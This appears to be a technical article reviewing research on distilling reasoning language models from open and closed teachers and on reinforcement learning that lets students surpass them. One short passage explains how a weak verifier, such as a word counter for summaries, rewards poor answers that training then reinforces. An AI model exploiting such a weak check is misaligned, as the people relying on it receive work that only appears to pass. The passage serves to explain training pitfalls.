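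A polished answer often gives a student little indication of how to reach it. A reasoning trace includes the working, with its false starts and corrections, so a student that imitates it practises a method. Guha and colleagues tested how much this matters by training a student on 12,000 examples with traces averaging 11,593 tokens. The student averaged 51.4% over four benchmarks. When the researchers cut the passages in which the teacher reconsidered its work, the traces shrank to an average of 328 tokens and the student's score fell to 26.3%.

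Another version kept the traces intact but removed every example longer than 2,048 tokens, and the student scored 34.2%. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, the student scored 42.3%. These students also trained on fewer examples, and easier problems tend to have shorter traces, so length may not explain the whole drop. Still, copying full traces clearly transferred more than style.

The 2023 paper was right, however, that the base model matters. It argued that companies could protect their lead by pretraining powerful models, and the R1 results show how much the outcome of copying the same teacher depends on the student's base model. Epoch AI doubts that a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad range of abilities.

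### Why the strongest model is often not the best teacher

A weaker model can be the better teacher, so a student does not simply inherit a fixed share of its teacher's ability. Guha and colleagues trained the same 7B student on mathematics problems and changed only the model that wrote the solutions. The student averaged 41.6 across the eight benchmarks with R1 as teacher and 44.2 with QwQ-32B, a smaller reasoning model from the Qwen team, even though R1 itself outscored QwQ-32B by 8% on GPQA and 23% on a set of engineering entrance-exam questions.

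In one of their comparisons, a closed teacher produced an even weaker student. Using about 1,000 mathematics problems, they trained one student on solutions from R1 and another on solutions from Anthropic's Claude 3.7. On GPQA, the R1 student scored 63.6% and the Claude student 51.5%, although Claude itself scored about 76%, higher than R1.

Part of the explanation may be that a student learns better from text resembling its own. *TraceForge* (2026) compared a strong teacher's traces with traces written in the style of the student's model family, keeping the questions and answers the same. Results were 3.7 and 7.1 points better with the student's family style. *Student-in-the-Loop Chain-of-Thought Distillation via Generation-Time Selection* (2026) tested a related idea with closed teachers. It took several solutions from the teacher and trained the student on the one to which the student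 assigned the highest probability, for an average gain of 4 points.

Unfamiliar text can't be the only problem, though. *DOPD* (2026) cites reports that very strong teachers can also be poor ones in on-policy distillation, where the student generates the text itself. In that setting, the teacher may assign high probability to tokens that the student would almost never generate.

The capacity gap is also easy to exaggerate. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) found it in only some settings. On tasks where the teachers differed greatly and distillation worked, the stronger teacher's students were better than the weaker teacher's or about as good. *Probing to Refine* (2026) replaced a closed teacher, Gemini 1.5 Pro, with a slightly weaker open one, and the student's results typically changed by only 1–2%. So a weak teacher isn't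 generally preferable, but among good teachers the highest-scoring one has no reliable advantage.

Larger projects have the same difficulty. Nathan Lambert writes in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that the teams behind OpenThoughts and *Olmo 3* (2025), a leading reasoning model with fully public training data, have struggled to update their recipes to use the strongest models as teachers. He says the best teacher is often "a smaller, surprising model". He adds that open models may be easier to distil from because developers can modify and experiment with them. If so, restricting access to the best closed models would slow open developers less than one would expect from the gap in benchmark scores.

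### What copying a closed teacher has achieved

Students of a closed teacher are at a further disadvantage without access to its probabilities and traces. Without the probabilities, the student learns less about how sure the teacher was. Busbridge and colleagues found that students trained only on the teacher's most likely token at each position became overconfident, while students trained on all the probabilities had confidence that matched their accuracy well. Text sampled from a closed model preserves more of the teacher's uncertainty than the most likely tokens alone, but only if the developer collects many answers to similar questions. *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning* (2026) adds that in ordinary fine-tuning on a teacher's traces, the teacher can't adapt to what the student has or hasn't learned.

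Losing the traces may be a bigger handicap. Lambert thinks that data without the reasoning would be "very hard to train on". *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports a less extreme result. In its tests on school mathematics, students learned most from closed models' full traces and generally least from answers alone. Students trained on summaries fell in between and still gained a meaningful amount. But school mathematics is easy for current models, and a summary may leave out much more of what matters in a long, difficult task.

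The 2026 results from closed teachers are consistent with a cap but too few to establish one. Baseten's *Distillation without the dark* describes an attempt to replace the missing probabilities with a second model that learns to tell the student's answers from the teacher's. The student then trains to make its answers harder to distinguish. Baseten, which sells model training, used 20,000 answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to train a student with 4 billion weights. A judging model preferred this student to one that had only imitated the text, but still scored GPT-5.2 higher. In an earlier experiment that Baseten cites, a student of GPT-5-Chat rose from 45.8 to 48.9 on a similar measure, recovering 0.53 of the gap to its teacher's score of 51.7.

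Both students were very small and learned to imitate their teacher's answers, so a score above the teacher's would have been surprising. There are few clear public examples of a student outscoring a closed teacher by copying alone. Guha and colleagues report one with an open teacher, R1, on a narrow legal task, where a 7B student scored 0.819 and R1 scored 0.739.

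## Can reinforcement learning after distillation take the student past its teacher?

After distillation, a student can continue training without its teacher, through reinforcement learning on problems whose solutions a verifier can check. This training does not depend directly on the teacher's ability, and several students have since outperformed their teachers on some programming or mathematics tests while trailing them on others. Almost all of the evidence comes from open teachers.

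### How reinforcement learning with a verifier works

Many developers use a method called group relative policy optimisation. Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Nemotron-Cascade*, describe the version that the chip company Nvidia used to train a family of open models. The model first writes a group of attempts at the same problem, often eight. A verifier then gives each attempt a reward, such as 1 for a program that passes every test and 0 for any other. The next step compares each reward with the average for the group:

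$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$, $G$ is the number of attempts in the group, and $A_i$ is the advantage of attempt $i$. Training then adjusts the weights to make each token more likely in its position if its attempt has a positive advantage, and less likely if the advantage is negative. The adjusted model writes new attempts, and the cycle repeats for hundreds of steps.

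Suppose two of eight attempts succeed. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of 1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. If only one attempt succeeds, its advantage is 2.65, but if seven succeed, each gets 0.38. A rare success therefore changes the model much more than another success on a problem it already solves.

Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, so reinforcing a correct solution that contains a pointless detour also makes the detour more likely. Failed attempts contain such detours too and make them less likely, and over many attempts the two effects largely cancel. The need for many attempts is one reason reinforcement learning takes much more computation than on-policy distillation, in which the teacher scores each token separately.

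### Why the teacher's level is no longer a limit

In distillation, the loss is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. Reinforcement learning tries to maximise a different quantity, the average reward:

$$J=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[r(x,y)\right]$$

Here $x$ is a problem, $y$ is an attempt by the student and $\pi$ is the student's probability of writing it. With rewards of 0 and 1, $J$ is highest when every attempt succeeds. The teacher's probabilities don't appear in $J$, so a solution the teacher would never have written earns the full reward if it passes the tests.

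Many developers also subtract a penalty, with strength $\beta$, for drifting away from the model they started with. If that model is a close copy of the teacher, the penalty might seem to bring the cap back. It doesn't, as the solution in Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, makes clear. The best student under the penalty has probabilities

$$\pi(y\mid x)\propto\pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

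where $\pi_0$ is the starting model. With rewards of 0 and 1, this multiplies the odds of success by $e^{1/\beta}$. A student that starts as an exact copy of a teacher with a 40% success rate would reach 83% if $\beta$ were 0.5. Wang, Lee and colleagues left the penalty out altogether.

The information argument for a cap also fails here, because the test suite gives the student information that doesn't come from the teacher. A pass or a fail carries at most one bit, far less than a worked solution, so the student needs a great many attempts.

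Reinforcement learning can work without a teacher. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning with no example answers, and the model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, according to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025).

The quality of the verifier becomes the new limit on the student. Wang, Lee and colleagues give the example of a prompt that asks for a summary within 300 words. A verifier that only counts words gives full marks to a terrible summary if it is short enough, and training then makes such summaries more likely. For the same reason, the researchers removed programming problems whose tests were too limited to catch a wrong program. Much less of this kind of training is possible in fields where checking an answer is slow or unreliable.

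### Why it helps to copy first

If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero, so the student learns nothing from the problem. The same happens if all eight succeed. With a success rate of $p$ per attempt, the chance that a group of eight contains both a success and a failure is

$$1-p^8-(1-p)^8$$

At a success rate of 0.1%, fewer than 1% of groups are useful. At 5%, about 34% are, and at 30%, about 94%. A student whose success rate rises from 0.1% to 5% by copying still solves few problems, but about 40 times as many of its practice groups are useful. The formula for the penalised student leads to the same conclusion, because multiplying odds of zero by any number still gives zero.

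Developers also choose problems to suit the student. After each pass through their mathematics problems, Wang, Lee and colleagues dropped those the student had solved every time or never. They put back a random 10% of the hard ones, in case the student could now solve them, and 1% of the easy ones, in case it had forgotten how. About 90% of the training examples then gave a useful signal.

Researchers were combining imitation with reinforcement learning before reasoning models existed. In 2018, DeepMind researchers trained new game-playing agents both to score well in the game and to imitate agents they had already trained, a method they called kickstarting. The weight on imitation could fall during training, and students could end up scoring higher than their teachers.

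### Students that passed their teachers

The best-documented case is the larger model in *Nemotron-Cascade*. Wang, Lee and colleagues started from an open base model with 14 billion weights and trained it on answers written mostly by DeepSeek-R1 and its updated version, R1-0528, which has 671 billion. They then applied several stages of reinforcement learning. The table compares the student with R1-0528. LiveCodeBench is a collection of programming-contest problems, and SWE-bench Verified consists of faults in real software for the model to repair. The last column gives the share of the post-distillation gap that reinforcement learning closed.

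| Test | Student after copying | Student after reinforcement learning | Teacher | Share of remaining gap closed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 66.1% | 77.5% | 74.8% | 1.31 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 63.1% | 74.6% | 73.3% | 1.13 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, easy | 57.7% | 68.9% | 63.9% | 1.81 |
| AIME 2024 | 86.9% | 89.7% | 91.4% | 0.62 |
| AIME 2025 | 81.1% | 83.3% | 87.5% | 0.34 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 34.5% | 43.1% | 57.6% | 0.37 |
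| GPQA | 68.3% | 69.6% | 81.0% | 0.10 |

In the table, the student passed its teacher only on contest programming. It gained least on GPQA, the science test that depends most on knowledge. This makes sense, since a reward can indicate that an answer was wrong but can't supply the fact the student was missing. A related model with 8 billion weights came close to the teacher on LiveCodeBench v5, at 74.3%, and trailed it on v6, at 71.1%.

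The 1.3-point lead on LiveCodeBench v6 amounts to about six of its 454 problems. If the two scores are treated as independent, the 95% interval runs from roughly 4 points behind to 7 ahead. The wider leads on v5 and the Pro set make chance a less likely explanation, although v5 and v6 share many problems. The researchers also used officially reported scores for other models when available, so the two models may not have been tested under the same conditions on every benchmark. Leaked answers are a less likely cause, because the researchers used different problems for distillation and reinforcement learning and removed training problems that shared long runs of words with the tests.

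Most of the improvement came from the first stage of reinforcement learning, which did not run programs against tests. It used a reward model, which is a model trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer. This stage raised the student's score on LiveCodeBench v6 from 63.1% to 72.3%, although the researchers had left mathematics and contest programming out of it. They explain that the student became less wordy and repetitive than it had been after distillation, and so reasoned better within its length limit. Later training against test suites raised the score from 72.4% to 74.8%, which took the student past its teacher. On v5, the student was already slightly ahead of its teacher after the first stage.

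The teacher also influenced which problems the student practised on. Wang, Lee and colleagues removed programming problems that R1-0528 failed in all eight attempts, so the student trained only on problems its teacher could sometimes solve. The student may only have learned to solve such problems more reliably, and pass@1 scores can't show whether it also gained new abilities.

In a cleaner before-and-after comparison, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) added reinforcement learning to students that DeepSeek itself had distilled from R1 (*Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*). The average score of the 32B student on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and LiveCodeBench rose from 57.8% to 72.8%, and that of the 7B student from 43.6% to 57.5%. After distillation alone, the 32B student had been about seven points behind R1 on AIME. With reinforcement learning, it passed R1 on both AIME tests and was about level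 with it on LiveCodeBench.

A newer student with a stronger teacher only matched that teacher. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a student with 30 billion weights, of which it uses 3 billion per token. Its programming teacher was the 120-billion-weight version of gpt-oss. After reinforcement learning, the student scored 87.2% on LiveCodeBench v6 and the teacher 87.0%, a difference of about one problem. They had the same estimated rating in simulated programming contests, and the teacher was slightly ahead on the easy and medium problems of LiveCodeBench Pro. The student did better when it could run Python code, but the paper gives no score for the teacher with that tool.

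*Nemotron-Cascade 2* also reports that training one skill could damage another. To fix this, the researchers saved the student at several points during training and used the earlier version that was best at each skill to teach the current one. On AIME 2025, this on-policy distillation raised the score from 89.9% to 92.0% within 30 steps, whereas reinforcement learning reached 91.0% after 25.

### Using the teacher as a direction

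Ordinary distillation trains the student to match its teacher, while reinforcement learning with a verifier does not use the teacher. Three methods from 2026 fall between the two, using the teacher to decide which way to change the student without limiting the student to the teacher's level.

*Learning beyond Teacher* presents one called reward extrapolation, or ExOPD. It needs a reference model, usually the student before distillation. If $q$ is the teacher's probability, $\pi_0$ the reference model's and $\pi$ the student's, the ideal student satisfies

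$$\log\pi=\log q+(\lambda-1)\left(\log q-\log\pi_0\right)+\text{constant}$$

The constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. With $\lambda=1$, the student matches the teacher, as in ordinary on-policy distillation. With $\lambda$ above 1, the student continues past the teacher in the direction from the reference model to the teacher. Suppose there are two possible answers, and the reference model gives the right one a probability of 20% and the teacher gives it 50%. The student would give it 59% with $\lambda=1.25$ and 67% with $\lambda=1.5$.

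This calculation doesn't check whether the answer is right. If the teacher had moved towards a wrong answer, the student would move further towards it. The method therefore relies on the teacher's training having mostly improved the model. It also works only up to a point. In the experiments, $\lambda=1.25$ worked well, but 1.5 could make training unstable and lower the scores.

The teacher in the main experiments was a copy of the student that had already gone through reinforcement learning. On four sets of competition mathematics problems, the average score of the student with 4 billion weights rose from 15.4% to 48.0%, compared with 46.0% for the teacher. To check whether the teacher was undertrained, the researchers gave it another 100 steps of reinforcement learning. It reached 46.9%, still below the student's score after only 50 steps of distillation. The researchers also combined a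 mathematics teacher and a programming teacher into a single student that outscored each of them in its own field. But when a student of the same size learned from a much larger teacher, with 30 billion weights, it scored 45.3%, compared with the teacher's 59.7%.

Fang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned*, trained a student that outperformed its 30-billion-weight teacher. They first measured where a student and its teacher disagreed while solving mathematics problems. The average disagreement was 3.5 times as large on style tokens, such as connecting phrases and formatting, as on mathematical ones. Ordinary on-policy distillation changes the student most where the disagreement is largest, so a large part of the training goes into matching the teacher's style.

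Their alternative, SD-OPD, compares the student with its own base model to measure how much later training has made each token more or less likely. The size of this change determines the strength of each update. The method uses the teacher's probabilities only to block updates when the teacher doesn't favour a change in the same direction. It repeats the comparison as the student improves.

The 8B student averaged 76.11% on six mathematics tests, compared with 73.82% for the teacher, and scored higher than the teacher on four of the six. In the other four pairings of student and teacher, the student's average stayed below the teacher's. The teacher's role was small but still essential. In an experiment with a 1.7B student, removing the teacher made training collapse into answers a few tokens long, and the score fell to zero on every test.

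Some of the 8B student's gain may be ability it already had. Fang and colleagues tested it with its long reasoning mode switched off. It scored 26.5% on AIME 2024 and 20.4% on AIME 2025 before SD-OPD, and 80.4% and 69.0% after. Wang, Lee and colleagues list the original model, with reasoning switched on, at 76.0% and 67.3%. The two papers used different test settings, but the similar scores suggest that training largely taught the model to reason at length again without being asked. In the researchers' records for a 1.7B student, the average answer grew from about 1,700 tokens to 6,000 within 20 steps.

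Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. OPD*, bring the verifier back in. The student writes several attempts and a verifier scores them. From these scores, the method estimates the direction in which the student's weights should move to earn more reward, written $\nabla R$. The teacher's score for each token $t$ calls for its own change to the weights, $g_t$. The method then compares the two:

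$$c_t=g_t\cdot\nabla R,\qquad w_t=\text{clip}\left(1+\kappa c_t,\;w_{\min},\;w_{\max}\right)$$

If the teacher's correction points the same way as the reward, $c_t$ is positive and the correction gets a weight $w_t$ above 1; if it points the other way, the weight is lower. $\kappa$ sets how strongly the weights react, and the clip keeps them between two fixed bounds. A correction to a faulty step should therefore count for much more than the teacher's preference for a different phrase.

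The table gives the main results for the three methods. Each score is an average over several tests, and the papers used different tests, so scores can be compared only within a row.

| Method and subject | Student | Teacher | Student before | Ordinary on-policy distillation | New method | Teacher's score |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ExOPD, mathematics | 4B | 4B after reinforcement learning | 15.4% | 46.5% | 48.0% | 46.0% |
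| ExOPD, mathematics | 4B | 30B | 15.4% | 42.6% | 45.3% | 59.7% |
| SD-OPD, mathematics | 8B | 30B | 37.0% | 65.7% | 76.1% | 73.8% |
| SD-OPD, mathematics | 4B | 30B | 36.1% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 73.8% |
| Dr. OPD, mathematics | 4B | 4B after reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 55.6% | 57.8% | 55.2% |
| Dr. OPD, mathematics | 1.7B | 4B | 22.6% | 25.3% | 35.0% | 34.1% |
| Dr. OPD, programming | 1.7B | 4B | 41.4% | 43.4% | 48.4% | 52.7% |

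The 1.7B student beat its 4B teacher in mathematics by only 0.9 points, and the comparison favoured the student in two ways. The teacher scored 34.1%, far below the 55.2% that the same model reached after reinforcement learning. The researchers also tested each student on the test problems themselves every ten steps and reported its best score, whereas the teacher had a single fixed score.

*Dr. OPD* also has some evidence on how much early success matters. In mathematics, the method beat ordinary on-policy distillation by 1.8 points for a 1.7B student that had only been pretrained and started at 5.2%, and by 9.7 points for the student that started at 22.6%. The researchers attribute the smaller gain to the weaker student's shortage of successful attempts. That can't be the whole explanation, because in programming the weaker student started at 3.7% and benefited more than the stronger one.

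*Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) adds a teacher to reward-based training. When an attempt succeeds, the method gives more of the credit to tokens to which the teacher also assigns high probability, and when an attempt fails, it ignores the teacher. The method raised the average score of DeepSeek's 1.5B student of R1 on ten mathematics tests from 31.7% to 40.0%, compared with 36.9% for reinforcement learning alone and 35.3% for on-policy distillation alone. These results compare training methods and don't show whether the student passed its teacher, but they suggest that a teacher remains useful once a verifier supplies the reward.

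### Closed teachers

All of these intermediate methods need the teacher's probabilities for tokens that the student wrote, which closed services normally withhold. ExOPD worked even better when it also used the version of the teacher from before its reinforcement learning, which the maker of a closed model is even less likely to share. When Fang and colleagues used a teacher from another model family, its vocabulary differed from the student's, so they had to restrict the student to tokens that both models shared. The three methods show that a student can surpass its teacher, but they don't show an open student surpassing a closed teacher.

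Once a student has learned what it can from a closed model's text, its developer can continue with reinforcement learning, which needs only problems and a way to check the answers. But the students of R1, R1-0528 and gpt-oss began from better training text than a closed service would provide, because those open models show their full reasoning. OpenAI didn't have to rely on a closed service's text in its own security experiment either, because it had its model's exact traces.

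A small study with closed teachers found no benefit from reinforcement learning after distillation. In a bachelor's thesis at Leiden University, *Reinforcement Learning for Training Small LLMs by Distillation*, Li (2025) trained an open 32B model on 1,000 solutions from either OpenAI's GPT-4.1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Each student then underwent reinforcement learning on 100 problems, with three attempts at each.

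| Model | GSM8K | AIME 2024 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Student before training | 47.8% | 1.7% |
| After copying GPT-4.1 | 49.5% | 1.7% |
| After copying GPT-4.1, then reinforcement learning | 46.3% | 1.7% |
| After copying Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.3% | 1.7% |
| After copying Claude Sonnet 4, then reinforcement learning | 49.8% | 1.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 93.5% | 36.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 94.5% | 35.0% |

The differences among the students are too small to support firm conclusions. Li tested them on 200 GSM8K questions with two answers per question, so the standard error of a difference between two students is about 3.5 to 5 points. The AIME score corresponds to one correct answer out of 60. The starting score of 47.8% is also strangely low for a 32B model on school mathematics, which suggests something in the test setup hid part of its ability.

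The training was also tiny. Li cut the reinforcement learning problems from a planned 3,000 to 100 because of software faults and cost, whereas Wang, Lee and colleagues used thousands in each subject. Over those 100 steps, the average reward rose, fell steeply and recovered, so training had not stabilized when it ended. The thesis shows that a little reinforcement learning doesn't reliably improve a distilled student, but its experiment was too small to show whether a serious attempt with a closed teacher would fail.

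## Does that training add new abilities or only make old ones more reliable?

The leads described so far are in average score, and a student can outscore its teacher on average without solving any problem that the teacher couldn't solve in a few tries. On a test of 100 problems, for example, suppose the teacher solves each of 80 problems on half its attempts and never solves the other 20. The student solves each of 60 of those 80 on nine attempts out of ten and never solves the rest. With one attempt per problem, the student scores 54% and the teacher 40%. With two attempts, both solve about 60 problems. With ten, the teacher solves nearly all 80, while the student still solves 60.

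Someone who gets only one try would prefer this student, while someone who can easily check results would prefer the teacher. If reinforcement learning only makes existing abilities more reliable, safety testers could estimate how much it might improve a student by giving the student several hundred attempts at each problem before that training. If it adds new abilities, that estimate could be too low.

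### Where the curves cross

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared Llama and Qwen models of 7 to 32 billion weights before and after reinforcement learning. It measured pass@k, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts, with $k$ up to 128 on most mathematics tests and up to 1,024 on the AIME 2024 and AMC23 competitions. The trained models led at $k=1$, in some cases by nearly 30 points, but the starting models overtook them when $k$ reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a test with many physics problems, the 32B starting model was about 9 points ahead at $k=128$.

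Yue and colleagues also trained a 7B Qwen model themselves and tested it during training on 821 competition problems they had kept out of the training data.

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Single-attempt accuracy nearly tripled, while the number of problems the model could solve in 256 attempts fell by about 43. The loss came mainly with longer training. Across six training algorithms, pass@256 on these problems ended between 67.0% and 69.7%, which is hardly a change.

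The solved problems also overlapped heavily. On AIME 2024, the same 7B starting model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. A version that other researchers had trained with reinforcement learning solved 19, all among those 23. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar result on school mathematics. A small model got 29 problems right only after reinforcement learning, but the starting model could solve each of them within 64 attempts.

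Copying a teacher had the opposite effect. Yue and colleagues found that DeepSeek's 7B student of R1 scored well above its starting model at every $k$, so the teacher's text had widened the range of problems it could solve. But DeepCoder, a 14B student of R1 with reinforcement learning added, showed the same pattern as the other models trained with reinforcement learning.

### Why imitation spreads and reinforcement concentrates

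The two kinds of training treat a second correct solution differently. If a teacher writes each of two solutions half the time, a student that does the same has an imitation loss of 0.69. A student that writes the first solution 99% of the time has a loss of 2.31, and the loss grows without limit as the chance of the second approaches zero. Imitation therefore makes a student keep some probability on everything its teacher writes, including mistakes, which lowers the student's accuracy on a single attempt.

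Reinforcement learning gives both students full marks because all their attempts succeed, so the second student gets no extra reward for using the solution it neglects. Whichever solution happens to appear more often early in training is reinforced more, which makes it even more common. This does no harm on that problem, but the model may later be given one that only the neglected method can solve.

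Some on-policy distillation methods also concentrate probability. They minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence in the reverse direction,

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{q(a)}$$

where $\pi$ is the student's probability and $q$ the teacher's. Because this averages over the student's own answers, dropping the second solution entirely costs 0.69 and no more. Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger*, prove that the ordinary imitation loss pushes up a lower bound on the likelihood of success, which helps at any number of attempts. They also prove that a step on the reverse loss can make a student worse even when its teacher is better. If the student gives a mediocre answer much more often than the teacher does, the step takes probability away from that answer, and some of it can go to a bad one.

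*The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compared imitation and reinforcement learning using the same 7B starting model and the same mathematics dataset. On Minerva, reinforcement learning scored 40.8% with one attempt and imitation scored 36.0%. With 256 attempts, imitation reached 66.9%, the starting model 63.2% and reinforcement learning 55.2%. On 675 olympiad problems, the model became able to solve 49 new ones after imitation and could no longer solve 25, while after reinforcement learning it gained 25 and lost 61.

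But lost variety doesn't explain everything. When Yue and colleagues raised the temperature of their trained models until the output was as varied as the starting model's, pass@k improved only slightly.

Distillation followed by reinforcement learning should work well if distillation widens the range of problems a student can solve and reinforcement learning helps it solve them reliably. Javaheri and colleagues found that this sequence beat either method alone for small models on mathematics.

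### Did the starting models only guess?

Pass@k on mathematics tests usually counts a correct final answer, however the model reached it. AIME has only 1,000 possible answers, so a program that guessed at random would have a 12% chance of hitting the right one within 128 attempts and a 64% chance within 1,024. A starting model whose answers vary widely might therefore catch up partly through luck.

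*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore counted an attempt only if its reasoning was also correct. An 8B model judged each attempt's reasoning several times, and the researchers checked some of the hardest cases by hand. By this measure, a 32B model trained with reinforcement learning stayed clearly ahead of its starting model on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, up to $k=1{,}024$. AIME 2025 is the better evidence because its problems appeared after the starting model's training data ended.

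The objection is weaker on other benchmarks. Wen and colleagues saw little difference on MATH500 and AMC23, which the starting model could already solve in a few tries, and no improvement on Minerva. Yue and colleagues found the same crossing curves on programming tests, where it is very hard for a program to pass a full test suite by luck. Yue and colleagues also read the models' reasoning on hard mathematics problems. Of 25 school problems that the starting model rarely solved, it produced at least one sound solution to 24, and the trained model did so for 23. On the hardest AIME problems, the starting model did so for 5 of 6 and the trained model for 4 of 6, which is too few problems to say much about AIME as a whole.

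Guessing probably explains a good part of the crossing on AIME and much less of the crossing on programming. Wen and colleagues' result still doesn't show that the trained model learned new methods, because their test would miss correct reasoning that appears once in 10,000 attempts before training.

### Training for longer

Another reply to Yue and colleagues is that the training runs were too short. In the 2025 ProRL project, researchers at Nvidia continued reinforcement learning on DeepSeek's 1.5B model distilled from R1 for much longer than usual, with measures to keep its answers varied. They reported that this extended what the model could solve. Wu and colleagues, who include several of the ProRL researchers, later evaluated the resulting model with 1,024 to 16,384 attempts per question on most tests.

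The second version of the ProRL model solved 48 questions that its starting model never solved, 39 of them outside mathematics, but failed on 175 that the starting model had solved. If the two models were equally capable, luck would produce about as many gains as losses, so luck doesn't explain this imbalance. On one hard type of graph-colouring puzzle, a single attempt succeeded 12% of the time before training and 96% after, but with 2,048 attempts both models solved every puzzle. On a few other puzzle types, the ProRL model still did better at the largest number of attempts tested.

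Some of the 175 losses may be questions the starting model had only guessed correctly. On AIME 2024, the starting model reached 93.3% with 8,192 attempts and the first ProRL model reached 83.3%, but guessing random numbers that many times would score almost 100%. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that occasional false passes matter with so many attempts. Bigger models also lost fewer questions. Two 14B models lost 23 each and gained 8 and 16.

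### Learning to combine known skills

A model can know every step of a solution without knowing any complete solution. Yuan and colleagues (2025) taught models two functions, $f$ and $g$, separately, and found that reinforcement learning could then teach them $f(g(x))$. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, applied the same idea to three small models. One operation rotated a string of five digits and the other changed its first digit. Each test problem required two to four operations in sequence, including at least one of each kind. Some models learned only the separate operations, while others also saw 100 examples that combined them.

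| Model | Combined examples | pass@1 before | pass@1 after | pass@64 before | pass@64 after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100 | 6.4% | 45.2% | 18.0% | 48.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100 | 4.6% | 31.1% | 7.3% | 32.2% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0 | 0% | 47.6% | 0% | 50.0% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 100 | 54.8% | 97.9% | 63.3% | 99.1% |

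All six models could carry out the separate operations almost perfectly, but two of the three that had seen no combinations learned nothing from reinforcement learning. The third, Gemma, did learn, and Qu found the reason in the training logs. Before reinforcement learning, Gemma had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts, and those few successes were enough to learn from. Where training worked, pass@64 rose along with pass@1, so these models became able to solve more problems.

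This also helps reconcile studies that seem to disagree. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (Cheng, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested questions that required combining memorised facts with facts in the prompt. It concluded that reinforcement learning creates new combinations only if a model first masters both skills separately. But the model already answered 24% to 35% of the combined questions before reinforcement learning. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), where correct attempts were rare, direct reinforcement learning on chains of four text operations left accuracy below 3%. Supervised practice on combinations raised accuracy to about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to about 50%.

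The choice of practice problems also matters. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that models trained on separate mathematical skills mostly failed on problems that required combining two of them. In *Composition-RL* (2026), training on two-part problems raised a 4B model's accuracy on three-part problems from 40% to 69%, and a 30B model's from 58% to 78%.

A few examples from a teacher can supply the first successes for reinforcement learning to build on. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) identified problems that a model solved rarely or never in 256 attempts. The study trained the model on a teacher's solutions to 20 of these, applied reinforcement learning, and repeated the cycle three times. Across five models with 7 or 8 billion weights, average pass@256 on mathematics rose by 9.8 points, whereas ordinary reinforcement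 learning lowered it by 0.5. In 226 of the 538 cases where a starting model had failed every attempt at a problem, the trained model solved it at least once, but the trained models also failed 38 problems they had solved before.

Part of that gain may be ability the models already had. Cai and colleagues list Qwen3-8B at 0% on both AIME tests with one attempt. Its scores in *Nemotron-Cascade*, with reasoning mode on, are far higher, so something in Cai and colleagues' test setup evidently hid much of its skill. Even where training did extend what the student can solve, the teacher's solutions helped produce that gain, so it doesn't show that the student can solve anything the teacher can't.

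### Abilities that seem to be new

The clearest case of a model gaining a new ability did not involve a teacher. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) turned an old computer game about sorting robots into a programming language that no model could have seen in pretraining. On one family of puzzles, a 4B model failed all 128 attempts at each problem. Training that rewarded only complete solutions taught it nothing, because every attempt earned zero reward.

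The researchers then gave partial credit for each test a program passed. Once complete solutions began to appear very occasionally, they switched back to rewarding only those. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, or roughly 350,000 attempts, then climbed abruptly to nearly 100%. If the starting model had solved even one in 4,000 attempts, it would probably have shown a success in the original test, so it is a stretch to call this an improvement in reliability.

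The partial credit was essential, and many laboratory procedures give no sign of being nearly right comparable to a program passing seven tests out of ten. Sun and colleagues found that models trained this way on simulation problems could handle harder versions and new combinations, but still failed when a problem needed a qualitatively different approach. *OMEGA* reports accuracy near zero on mathematics problems of that kind. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models that had learned only to reason forwards, or only backwards, applied that method to longer problems but did not learn the other one.

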